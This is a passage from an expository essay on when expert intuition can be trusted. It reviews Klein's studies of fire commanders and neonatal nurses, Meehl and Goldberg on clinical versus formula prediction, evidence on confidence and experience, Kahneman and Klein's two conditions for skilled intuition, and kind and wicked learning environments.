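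However, selection can reverse it if early success also helps people into the comparison group in other ways. A teenage star may get funding and a place in a national squad that keep her in the sport as an adult, while a late developer has to be outstanding to get in. An early reputation might also help a scientist to a Nobel nomination. Michel Nivard argues that the negative slope among elite performers is a mechanical result of selecting them, in a critique that appears in Punditokraterne's Danish blog post *Selektions bias* (2025). *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint, reports simulations and data from chess and athletics in which such patterns depended strongly on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined the elite.

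Experience in other fields may still help scientists, since the three explanations are plausible and the critics haven't shown that selection accounts for the whole pattern. But comparing laureates with near-laureates can't show whether it does. Researchers would have to follow everyone who started out in a field, including the many who never came near a prize, or run an experiment in which some young scientists spend time in a second field and others don't.

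## The trained intuition of fire commanders and neonatal nurses

Counting the hours people have practiced doesn't show what they learned. In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues instead found people with long experience of making urgent decisions and asked them in detail how they had made particular ones. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 officers from seven American fire departments. The officers had an average of 23 years' firefighting experience, and all had at least 12. The researchers asked for incidents that were unusual or had tested the officer's command, and collected 32, nearly all of them fires.

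They divided these incidents into 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. By the officers' own estimates, 78% of the decisions took less than a minute. In most cases the commanders considered only one option. Klein and his colleagues had expected commanders under such pressure to compare just two, and had thought this a radical hypothesis.

| How the commander decided | Decision points | Share |
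|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar kind of situation and acted | 127 | 81% |
| Compared options | 18 | 12% |
| Worked out a new option for an unfamiliar situation | 11 | 7% |

(The paper's discussion gives 16 comparisons instead of 18.) Even the comparisons were simple. One commander had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away, and chose a ladder rather than the remains of the staircase because the ladder was safer.

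The commanders rarely thought of a particular earlier fire. In one of only three such cases, a chief saw a billboard above a burning building, remembered a billboard falling off a roof at an earlier fire, and had the crowd moved back. In general, their memories of hundreds of fires had apparently merged into patterns, which the researchers call prototypes.

Eight of the 18 comparisons came from a single fire, which burned for almost a week at an oil pumping station. The local firefighters had never seen anything like it, and their commander recalled that "our heads were like stone." They debated their options at length until they brought in consultants who had fought such fires and saw at once what to do. Firefighters compared options in 36% of the decisions at this fire, but in only 7% elsewhere. This suggests that people compare options when they have no experience to draw on, though these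 firefighters also had more time and usually decided as a group.

### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and colleagues summarised their findings as the recognition-primed decision model. A commander first recognises the situation as one of a familiar type. From this he knows what to aim for, which cues to watch, what should happen next and what people usually do in response. He considers the usual action first. If the situation fits the type well, he acts at once. If something about it is unusual, he imagines carrying out the action and looks for problems. He then adopts the action, repairs it, or rejects it and turns to the next most typical one. He never ranks several actions against each other. If events don't go as he expected, he reconsiders what kind of situation he is in.

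One of the fires shows most of these steps. A caller reported a fire in the basement of a four-storey apartment building. The captain saw no smoke or flames from outside. In the basement he found the laundry chute full of flames, and he recognised a fire climbing a vertical shaft, which firefighters attack from above. He assumed it had started only recently and that he could stop it at the second floor, so he never considered evacuating the building.

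His crews then reported that the fire had passed the first floor, and soon afterwards the second. Both times he kept the plan and sent another hose one floor higher. Then he heard that the third floor was burning too, and when he went round to the front, he saw flames rolling along the ceiling of the fourth-floor landing. He pictured the fire going up the chute to the top of the building and then along the hall. He recognised that he couldn't contain it without great risk to the residents, so he gave up his plan, called for more crews and made rescue the priority. The front stairs, which had hardly mattered before, became the way out for about twenty people.

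The captain's first plan failed because he had misjudged how far the fire had spread. Choosing among hoses more quickly or slowly would have made little difference. In this model, most of the skill is in assessing the situation, because a good assessment usually brings a workable action to mind.

The clearest example of imagining a plan and rejecting it is the rescue of a woman who was lying semi-conscious across the metal supports of a highway sign, below an overpass. The lieutenant in charge considered four options, one after another, in less than a minute. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens at the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger both her and his men. A second standard device, a strap, had the same problem, and he couldn't think of another way to use it that was simple enough to explain to his crew.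 Then he thought of the belt firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which has one buckle and goes on easily from behind.

The belt was far too big. The woman slid through it, luckily into the arms of another crew on a ladder below. The lieutenant realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. A drawback of stopping at the first plan that seems good enough is that nothing prompts a search for a better one that hasn't come to mind.

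People can also recognize that something is wrong without knowing what it is. Another captain was spraying water on a fire at the back of a house, but the room stayed very hot and was strangely quiet. He had no idea why, but he ordered his men out. The floor then collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. He attributed his decision to a "sixth sense." Klein and colleagues think he noticed a mismatch, since water should have cooled the room and a fire that hot should have been noisy. He evidently hadn't foreseen the collapse, because he was still inside, at a window, asking for another hose, and had to jump out.

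### What the nurses had noticed

Premature babies can become fatally ill from an infection within hours, and the early signs are slight. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study, by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, of neonatal intensive care nurses who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they did it, as Simon's account of intuition would predict.

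The researchers used cognitive task analysis, a family of interview methods for uncovering the cues and reasoning behind skilled work. The interviewer takes experts back through particular cases instead of asking for their rules, which they may be unable to state. Klein's interviews with fire commanders were an early version. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) describes the steps in detail for a later study, on a bowel disease that kills 20% to 40% of the babies who get it. The interviewer asked each nurse for a case in which the nurse had suspected the disease and been right. Together they drew a timeline and marked each point where the nurse's view of the baby had changed. The interviewer then asked what the nurse had seen, suspected and done at each point. Finally, the interviewer asked for a case where the suspicion had been wrong and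 one where the nurse had missed the disease.

Nursing textbooks mostly listed the signs without separating early ones from late ones. From the interviews, Militello sorted them into three groups:

- early signs in the gut, such as a swelling belly or hidden blood in the stool
- signs of infection, such as a change in colour, activity or breathing, or just the "look" of the baby
- late signs, such as a hard or discoloured belly and visible blood in the stool

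An experienced nurse who saw one or two early gut signs was slightly worried and looked for others. If she saw two or more, together with signs of infection, she usually told a doctor or the nurse in charge so that they could stop the baby's feeds. Any late sign was an emergency. The skill was in judging the signs together, because nearly every early sign has a harmless explanation on its own.

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's interviews also produced a list of cues. According to Kahneman and Klein, some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and Gamblian confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital, then built a programme to teach new nurses the early signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Other groups have since used the same kind of interview for training. For *Leveraging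 the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training for Early Recognition*, Patterson, Militello and colleagues (2016) interviewed 14 physicians, from interns to senior faculty, to build simulated sepsis cases with realistic cues.

The nurses' programme spread widely but was apparently never tested against patient outcomes. Kahneman and Klein report no such test, and there seems to be no published trial of whether babies were treated sooner, or survived more often, when their nurses had taken the course. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the plan for evaluating the interview findings was more modest: experienced and novice nurses would assess whether the resulting profile of nurses' decisions was valid and useful.

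Agreement among nurses doesn't show that the cues predict infection. If most healthy premature babies also look pale or sluggish at some point, a nurse who acts on these signs will raise many false alarms, and she may remember best the times she was right. Researchers could test the cues by having nurses record them for every baby before the blood results arrive, then comparing the infected babies with the rest. Even if the cues proved accurate, only a trial would show whether teaching them helps.

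### Weaknesses of the interview evidence

The studies of commanders and nurses describe how experienced people decide, but they hardly measure how well. Klein and colleagues say they were interested in how the commanders made decisions, not in whether the decisions were correct. They chose commanders by rank and experience, and some departments picked the officers themselves. Militello's experts were nurses whose managers had nominated them.

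Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that researchers in this tradition most often define expertise by peer opinion, but argue that peers can tell excellent practitioners from mediocre ones with the same experience. Colleagues may say, for instance, that a fire would not have spread so far under a different captain. Kahneman and Klein also require some evidence that the shared opinion reflects real success. This is a fair defence where colleagues see the results of each other's work, as firefighters often do.

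The evidence is less convincing for the nurses. Militello compared 14 experts nominated by managers, who had worked in neonatal intensive care for ten years on average, with five nurses who had worked there for two. To her surprise, she found few differences in how they assessed babies. She suggests that two years may be enough to learn the skill. She could also easily have missed a difference with only five nurses in the second group. Or the managers may have nominated people for reasons other than accuracy.

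The interviews also depend on memory. Most of the fires had happened within the past year, but the captain with the "sixth sense" was describing an event from ten years earlier. And in 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't report accurately what influenced their behaviour.

Klein and colleagues answered that they had asked commanders what they saw, heard and thought at particular moments, and never simply why they had acted. The researchers first looked for deliberate comparisons, and accepted another explanation only when they found none. The commanders insisted that they hadn't weighed alternatives, even when the questions invited them to say they had. The researchers had also chosen difficult incidents, which should have favoured deliberation. They still described their results as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

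Their answer deals well with the worry that commanders told the interviewers what the interviewers wanted to hear, but not with forgetting. A commander who thought of a second plan for two seconds and dropped it might not remember it a week later, let alone after a year.

The 81% also depends on what counts as a decision. The commanders usually couldn't name any alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have tried, and sometimes suggested options themselves. The researchers then counted each moment with at least two possible actions as a decision point. Adding more such moments would raise the share of decisions made by recognition, even if the commanders had thought in the same way. The researchers also didn't formally check whether two people would code the same incident alike. Militello did, and her two coders agreed well on cues and levels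 of concern but less well on what the nurses had done.

Finally, the fire study had no comparison group. Novices may also act on the first idea that comes to them, in which case considering only one option isn't a mark of expertise. If the model is right, experts should differ from novices in that their first idea is usually a good one. Kahneman and Klein cite two laboratory tests of the model, one with chess players (1995) and one with handball players (2003). In both, the first option that came to mind tended to be good, which supports this part of the model in games where researchers can rate the options independently.

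Klein and colleagues suggested that when training people who must decide in seconds, teaching them to list and compare options may help little, and that they may gain more from seeing many varied cases and learning to notice fine differences between them. For example, a spongy roof is a sign of fire directly below, but all roofs feel spongy to someone who hasn't walked on many. The researchers derived this advice from the model but had not yet tried it on anyone, and they called for more research before drawing up guidelines.

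## Clinicians whose confidence grows faster than their accuracy

Clinicians' judgments are easier to check than fire commanders', because researchers can compare clinicians' predictions about patients with what happened later.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians (mostly psychologists) and a simple statistical formula made predictions about the same people, such as how well they would do at college or whether they would break parole. The clinicians knew everything that went into the formula, and in several studies they knew much more. The formula still did at least as well in every study, according to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Meehl had originally counted one study as a win for the clinicians, but its statistics were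 wrong.

Some of the formulas were crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 Illinois parolees, such as age and number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that used only a student's high-school record and aptitude test score. The counsellors had this information plus other test results, an eight-page form and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, but men's grades less well.

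Wittman's 1941 study covered 343 patients with schizophrenia who were about to have electroshock treatment. Psychiatrists predicted the outcome correctly for about 45% of them, and a 30-item scale did so for about 81%. Many items on the scale were impressions psychiatrists were used to forming, for instance about a patient's type of character. The psychiatrists' observations were evidently useful, but the scale combined them better than the psychiatrists did.

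### Later comparisons and broken legs

Grove and Meehl also report a meta-analysis of 136 studies, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to business failure. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A difference counted as clear if it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% accuracy. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, and the clinicians' experience made little or no difference. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) gives the full analysis and puts the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. Clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person.

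Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found serious flaws in 89% of the studies underlying earlier reviews of risk assessment. Many had used legal or administrative decisions in place of a clinician's prediction, but a parole board may refuse release for reasons other than risk. A newer meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025), included only studies that directly compared tools with unstructured judgment. Across 31 studies and 45,673 judgments, the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better. Meehl's conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the flawed studies, at least for offending.

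Clinicians often object that a formula can't allow for rare but important facts. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. Grove and Meehl reply that if clinicians were usually right when they overruled a formula, they would beat it overall, and they don't.

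Grove and Meehl admit, though, that a clinician's good decisions to overrule a formula could be hidden among bad ones. Suppose a formula is right about 70 of 100 patients, and a clinician disagrees with it about 20. In 5 of these cases she has spotted a real "broken leg", a rare fact that the formula leaves out and that should change the prediction, and she is right in 4 of them. In the other 15 she has weighed the usual facts inconsistently, and she is also right in 4. Overall she is right about 66 patients, fewer than the formula. If she overruled the formula only in the 5 broken-leg cases, she would be right about 73. Grove and Meehl suggest that clinicians might do best to overrule a formula only in very clear cases, but they knew of no study that had tested this.

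### Why a model of a clinician can beat the clinician

Most such formulas rely on records of past outcomes. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a formula built without those records could improve on clinicians. He used data that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists, who each rated how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's profile on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed the patients, so Goldberg could check the ratings against those diagnoses.

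For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weights on the questionnaire's 11 scales that best reproduced that psychologist's own ratings. This model of the psychologist used no information about the true diagnoses, yet for 25 of the 29 psychologists, its ratings matched the diagnoses better than the psychologist's own did. The margin was small, with an average correlation of .31 for the models and .28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

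The explanation is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired, bored or distracted may rate two identical profiles differently. These fluctuations have nothing to do with whether the patient is psychotic, so they make her ratings less accurate. The model avoids them because it applies her usual weights every time.

The model also loses something. A psychologist may notice that two high scores mean more together than either does alone, and a weighted sum leaves this out. Goldberg compared the gain and the loss with these equations:

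psychologist's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

model's accuracy = G × Rₑ

- Rₑ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best possible weighted sum of the scales. It was .46.
- Rₛ is the correlation between a psychologist's ratings and her model's. It averaged .77.
- G is the correlation between her model and the best weighted sum. It averaged .68.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the diagnoses and of her ratings that the weighted sums miss. It averaged .08.

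The model's accuracy is therefore .68 × .46, or about .31. The psychologist loses about .07 of that by departing from her own weights and regains about .05 through whatever insight those departures contain, which leaves her at about .29. Goldberg's figure is .28, and the two differ because the averages used here are rounded.

A low Rₛ doesn't by itself prove inconsistency, since someone who followed a complicated rule perfectly would also depart from a weighted sum. But if the rule were good, C should have been higher. Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, which cancels out much of the random variation. The average correlated with the diagnoses at .35, better than the typical model, and a model of the average did slightly worse than the average itself. We would expect this if models help mainly by removing inconsistency, though averaging also cancels out individual psychologists'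 odd beliefs.

Kahneman and Klein consider inconsistency the only plausible explanation for the success of models of judges, and cite a large 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth in support. A later meta-analysis by Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann also found that these models succeed, and that their success is greater after correcting for measurement error.

Goldberg's method improves judgment without feedback, but the improvement is limited because the model copies a clinician's mistaken beliefs along with the sound ones. A formula based on outcomes, which just added three of the scales and subtracted two others, correlated with the diagnoses at .44, compared with .39 for the best of the 29 psychologists. Goldberg thought that where outcomes are available, experts should spend their time finding new cues and better ways to combine them, and leave the combining itself to a formula.

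### Confidence without accuracy

Daniel Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, when he was a young psychologist in the Israeli army assessing candidates for officer training. After watching them in field tests and interviewing them, he felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how well they would do in training and in combat. Reports from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Kahneman knew this, but was just as sure about the next candidate. He called this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

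In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp measured how such confidence grows. He gave eight practising clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students the case history of a real man in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the man's behaviour and attitudes, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Each question had five options, so guessing would get 20% right.

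| Material read so far | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the man | 26% | 33% |
| Childhood added | 23% | 39% |
| School and college years added | 28% | 46% |
| Army service and later life added | 28% | 53% |

Accuracy rose by about two percentage points, which could easily be chance, while confidence rose by about twenty points. By the end, the judges expected to be right almost twice as often as they were. They also changed fewer of their answers at each stage, perhaps because they had settled on a view of the man and were fitting the new material into it.

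The study used only one case, and its history may have contained too little relevant information for anyone's accuracy to rise much. Even then, the extra confidence would have been a mistake. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* pooled 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found a small but statistically significant tendency for more confident clinicians to be more accurate. Still, a clinician who becomes more confident while reading a longer file may not have become more accurate.

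### Years in practice

Experience seems to make clinicians' judgments more accurate, but by far less than most people would expect. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) pooled studies of 4,607 clinicians and found that those with more training or practice were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. If accuracy is normally distributed, a randomly chosen clinician from the more experienced group has about a 53% chance of being more accurate than one from the less experienced group. In studies from 1997 to 2010, which covered 6,685 clinicians, the difference was 0.16, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.26. *A comprehensive meta-reanalysis of the robustness of the experience-accuracy effect* (2015) again found a small benefit across four decades of research.

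These studies mostly compare different people. In 2016, Simon Goldberg (not the author of the 1970 study) and his colleagues published better evidence on whether clinicians improve, by tracking the same therapists' results over time. They studied more than 150 therapists and 6,500 patients and found that therapists became very slightly less effective over the years, though some improved (reported in Lagerberg, Boswell and colleagues, 2024, *Does Practice Make Perfect?*). Patients also became less likely to drop out early as their therapists gained experience.

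The main evidence on doctors is *Systematic review* (Choudhry and colleagues, 2005), which covers 62 comparisons between years in practice and quality of care. In 32 of them, more experienced doctors did worse on every measure, and in another 13 they did worse on some measures and no differently on the rest. Thirteen found no relation. In two, performance rose with experience and then fell. In one it rose on some measures, and in only one did it rise on all of them. The pattern was similar in the studies with the most objective outcome measures. The review counted results by direction and didn't pool them, so it gives no average size for the decline.

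Years in practice are a poor measure of expertise, however. A doctor may have practised for thirty years and treated few patients of the kind a study examines. In 2017 Tsugawa and colleagues compared death rates among older Americans within 30 days of admission to hospital. After adjustment for differences between patients, 10.8% died when the doctor was under 40, compared with 12.1% when the doctor was 60 or over. But among doctors who treated many such patients, the doctor's age made no difference. Regular practice may keep doctors from falling behind, although doctors who are getting worse might also cut back their hours.

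Older doctors also trained under older standards. Many of the studies that Choudhry and colleagues reviewed tested doctors' knowledge or whether they followed current guidelines. A doctor who qualified in 1970 could have become better at recognising heart failure and still score badly in 1995 for prescribing the drugs she learned about as a student. The review therefore suggests that practice alone often failed to keep doctors up to date, but it can't show that their judgment declines with age. The therapists' results in the 2016 study are harder to explain this way, because the study compared therapists with their own earlier results and measured how much patients improved.

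### Endoscopists after AI assistance

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues raised the possibility that experienced doctors can lose a skill within months. It covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

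The endoscopists may have come to rely on the AI and searched less carefully without it. But the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, also rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the endoscopists may have been more rushed. In the second period they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, which is below the earlier rate without it. AI assistance usually raises detection in trials, so the low rate suggests that the workload or the mix of patients had changed too.

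The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, and it covered only a few months. It justifies looking for loss of skill, but it is weak evidence that AI caused any. A better test would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for several months, then have both groups examine similar patients without it.

### Why cases teach so little

Clinicians learn so little from their cases partly because they often never find out what happened. Lewis Goldberg, who did the 1970 study, gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who has to judge from a telephone call how likely the caller is to attempt suicide. She only occasionally finds out what happened to a caller. After several years she will feel that she has learned from her work, even though she never found out whether most of her judgments were right.

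Even when clinicians hear about outcomes, they may remember their successes better than their mistakes. Grove and Meehl quote the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote that "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss." A psychologist who overruled a formula and turned out to be right can tell that story for years. She is less likely to remember the patients for whom the formula would have been right, and she may not know who they are unless she recorded both predictions.

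Treatment creates a different problem, because it can change the outcome the clinician was predicting. If the psychologist sends an ambulance to a caller and he survives, she can't tell whether she saved his life or overestimated the danger. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a cold will see nearly all his patients recover within a couple of weeks, as they would have without the drug. Every recovery seems to confirm his diagnosis, so he may become more confident with each patient he treats unnecessarily.

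People also mistake a coherent story for an accurate one. Oskamp's judges could presumably form a fuller picture of the man with each instalment, and Kahneman's candidates made sense to him as people. But details that fit together may add little evidence. If a candidate speaks firmly, sits upright and takes charge of a group exercise, all three behaviours may come from one trait, self-assurance, which may not make someone a good officer.

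A clinician can deal with faulty memory by writing down how likely she thinks an outcome is for each patient and later looking up what happened. She could also use these records to check whether she is overconfident. But to learn how her patients would have done without treatment, she would need to compare them with similar patients who didn't receive it.

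## Kahneman and Klein on when intuition can be trusted

Gary Klein had spent much of his career promoting expert intuition, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his demonstrating its failures. They expected to argue when they began comparing their views, but after several years they found that they agreed on most points. Their 2009 paper, subtitled "A Failure to Disagree", sets out when a professional's intuition deserves trust.

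The two sides disagreed partly because they used different standards. Researchers in Klein's tradition compare professionals with the best people in the same job, while those in Kahneman's compare them with a formula that makes the best use of the available information. An experienced clinician can be more accurate than a novice but less accurate than the formula, so both groups could be right about their own results. They had also studied different jobs. Shanteau (1992) had already noted in *Competence in experts* that decision researchers mostly studied experts who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive psychologists mostly studied experts who deal with static things, such as physicists.

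### The two conditions

If intuition is recognition, people can recognise only what the situation reveals and what they have had a chance to learn. From this Kahneman and Klein derive two conditions for skilled intuition:

1. The environment must be regular enough, meaning that it contains cues with a stable relationship to what happens next.
2. The person must have had an adequate chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback.

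A burning building that is about to collapse very probably shows some sign of it, even if commanders can't say what the sign is. There is no public sign that a share is about to rise, because buyers who saw one would already have pushed up the price. So a trader's hunch about a share deserves little trust, however long she has been trading. An environment can still be regular when its outcomes are uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but some bets are reliably better than others, and players can learn from experience which ones.

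A person may be unprepared for an environment even when it is regular. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Heat weakens steel predictably, but the firefighters had never had the chance to learn what losing the shielding would do.

Kahneman and Klein also claim that people with enough talent will eventually become skilled if they have valid cues and good feedback. This may take longer than one would expect. Collins, in *Expertise*, describes a 1991 experiment in which Ball and colleagues had 72 MBA students bid for a company 20 times, seeing the result after each bid. In the usual version of this puzzle, the company is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to its owner, who knows the value and accepts any bid that covers it. The company is worth 50% more to the buyer. If a student bids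 $60, the owner accepts only when the company is worth $60 or less to him. On average, that company is worth $30 to the owner and $45 to the student, who loses $15. Every bid above zero loses money on average, so the best bid is zero.

Only five of the 72 students worked this out. Collins concludes that expertise may fail to develop even when the conditions hold. But about a third of accepted bids make a profit, which makes the lesson harder to see, and 20 attempts isn't long practice. The experiment is better evidence for a narrower conclusion, that people don't learn quickly from immediate feedback when luck affects each result.

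### Why confidence is weak evidence

People who lack the relevant skill still have intuitions. Kahneman and Klein ask readers to guess the university grades of Julie, who could read fluently at the age of four. Most people immediately think of a grade about as impressive as her early reading. Since early reading predicts university grades only weakly, a better guess would be much closer to average. People have answered an easier question, how precocious Julie was, and converted the answer into a grade. They can't tell from the experience that they have done this.

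Kahneman and Klein therefore advise checking the two conditions and ignoring how sure an expert feels. This may be too strict for some jobs. Larrick and Feiler (2015) report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. But when American weather forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time, and experienced bridge players and racetrack bettors were also almost perfectly calibrated. All three groups had made many such estimates and soon found out the results. Confidence can be informative when people have had this kind of practice in judging probabilities, but someone still has to check that they have had it.

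### Experts at part of a job

Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are more skilled at some parts of their job than at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors who are good at checking unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail.

An expert's intuition can be reliable on one question and unreliable on another that sounds almost the same. A financial analyst may be good at judging how well a company will do but unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced, because the price already reflects other analysts' judgments. Larrick and Feiler give a similar example from sport, where pundits can estimate quite accurately how many points a football team will win by but can't predict which teams will do better than the betting market implies.

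Kahneman thinks one source of overconfidence is being skilled at some parts of a job but not others. A psychotherapist or an intelligence analyst gets plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, much of it encouraging, and then makes long-term judgments with the same confidence, even though feedback on those is late, sparse and ambiguous. Klein is more interested in experts who notice when a case fits no pattern they know, which he considers a skill in itself. The engineers and weather forecasters he has studied usually refuse to judge matters outside their field. Kahneman and Klein could both be right, because people whose mistakes have quick and obvious consequences have more chances to learn the limits of their skill.

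### What they still disagreed on

Kahneman and Klein agree about chess and share prices, but less about the many cases in between. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said most corporate decisions are not highly predictable but have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman was warier, especially about nearly unique decisions, because an executive may be sure of a product without considering that a rival is already further ahead.

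They also disagreed on checklists. Klein wants pilots to use them before take-off, but doubts their value in ambiguous situations, where it takes expertise to tell whether an item on the list applies. Kahneman thinks those are the situations that need checklists most, since a list can restrain overconfidence even if it can't prevent mistakes. He would also postpone intuition until the information has been collected, because an early guess, such as one about the price of a takeover, will influence all the thinking that follows. Klein fears that methods for avoiding errors can also suppress insights. Neither offered an experiment that would settle these points.

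Kahneman and Klein both like Klein's premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. Kahneman guessed that a premortem would usually improve a plan without causing anyone to abandon it.

Kahneman and Klein identify two situations in which formulas clearly beat people. In the first, the cues are so weak that people struggle to find them and use them consistently. In the second, the environment is so predictable that the main danger is a lapse of attention. Kahneman tends to see resistance to formulas as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein sees it as a reason to doubt that formulas will work as well in practice as on paper.

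### Shanteau's lists

Shanteau had reviewed the evidence on expert performance by occupation. Kahneman and Klein summarise his lists:

| Performance of experienced people | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |
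| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |

He then looked for what the tasks in each group had in common. The good performers tended to have tasks with predictable outcomes, plenty of experience and good feedback, which are Kahneman and Klein's conditions. They also tended to judge things that don't change while they are being judged. Most of the poor performers had to predict human behaviour, which has many hidden causes.

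Shanteau's lists are broadly consistent with a set of studies compiled by Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*. Professional security analysts' predictions of returns correlated only .12 with actual returns. Psychologists' and case managers' predictions of violence among prisoners correlated −.01 with what the prisoners did. The correlation was .75 for business staff forecasting *Time* magazine's advertising sales. Doctors' results were mixed, as the lists would suggest. The correlation was .47 for nuclear medicine physicians judging the probability of coronary artery disease, but almost exactly zero for three pathologists estimating from biopsy slides how long cancer patients would live.

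If expertise is fractionated, meaning that people can be skilled at some tasks in their occupation but not others, then judging expertise by occupation is crude. Physicists may be on the list of occupations with good expert performance because they solve physics problems well, which is a different task from choosing a problem to spend three years on.

### Kind and wicked environments

*Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) summarises the psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between kind and wicked learning environments. Feedback is accurate and reliable in a kind environment and absent or biased in a wicked one. Hogarth's example of a kind environment is the one meteorologists work in. *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (Brooker, 2019) quotes an abstract in which Hogarth and two colleagues later refined the idea. They distinguish the setting where people learn something from the setting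 where they use it, and call the environment kind when the information in the two closely matches.

Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked environment is a hospital ward in the early 20th century. A physician there often sensed that a particular patient was about to develop typhoid. He examined the patient's tongue with his fingers, and the patient later fell ill. But he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself. He got clear feedback that his predictions were correct, and more experience would only have made him more confident in his intuition. To discover the mistake, he would have had to write down some of his suspicions without touching those patients' tongues.

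Feedback can also mislead when part of it is missing. Larrick and Feiler describe experiments, published in 2013, in which people had to learn the demand for a product from past sales. Suppose customers want 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 units in five successive weeks, an average of 100, and a shop stocks 100 each week. It sells 60, 80, 100, 100 and 100, an average of 88. If the manager mistakes 88 for the average demand and stocks only that many, average sales over five similar weeks will fall to about 81, which seems to confirm that she was right to cut back. Her weekly sales figures are accurate, but they don't show how many customers left with nothing. Participants in the experiments underestimated demand in this way even when they had training in supply chains and were paid for accuracy.

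Sometimes people's choices keep them from seeing evidence about the alternatives. Someone who always drives home by the route she believes is fastest never learns how long the others take. Larrick and Feiler's model of a kind environment is a video game, where players can try a reckless jump, see at once that it fails, and start again without penalty.

The effect of delayed feedback is harder to assess than that of missing feedback. Larrick and Feiler count delay as a feature of wicked environments, but outside the laboratory it usually occurs alongside other problems. By the time an emergency doctor hears how a patient fared, other doctors have treated the patient, who may not have followed their advice. We can't tell from such cases how much the delay itself impairs learning. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same outcomes on the same cases, one group immediately and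 the other weeks later.

### The lens model equation

The equation that Lewis Goldberg used on his clinical psychologists also gives the first condition a number. It comes from the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which people see an outcome only through cues, as if through a lens. With rₐ standing for accuracy, the equation is:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

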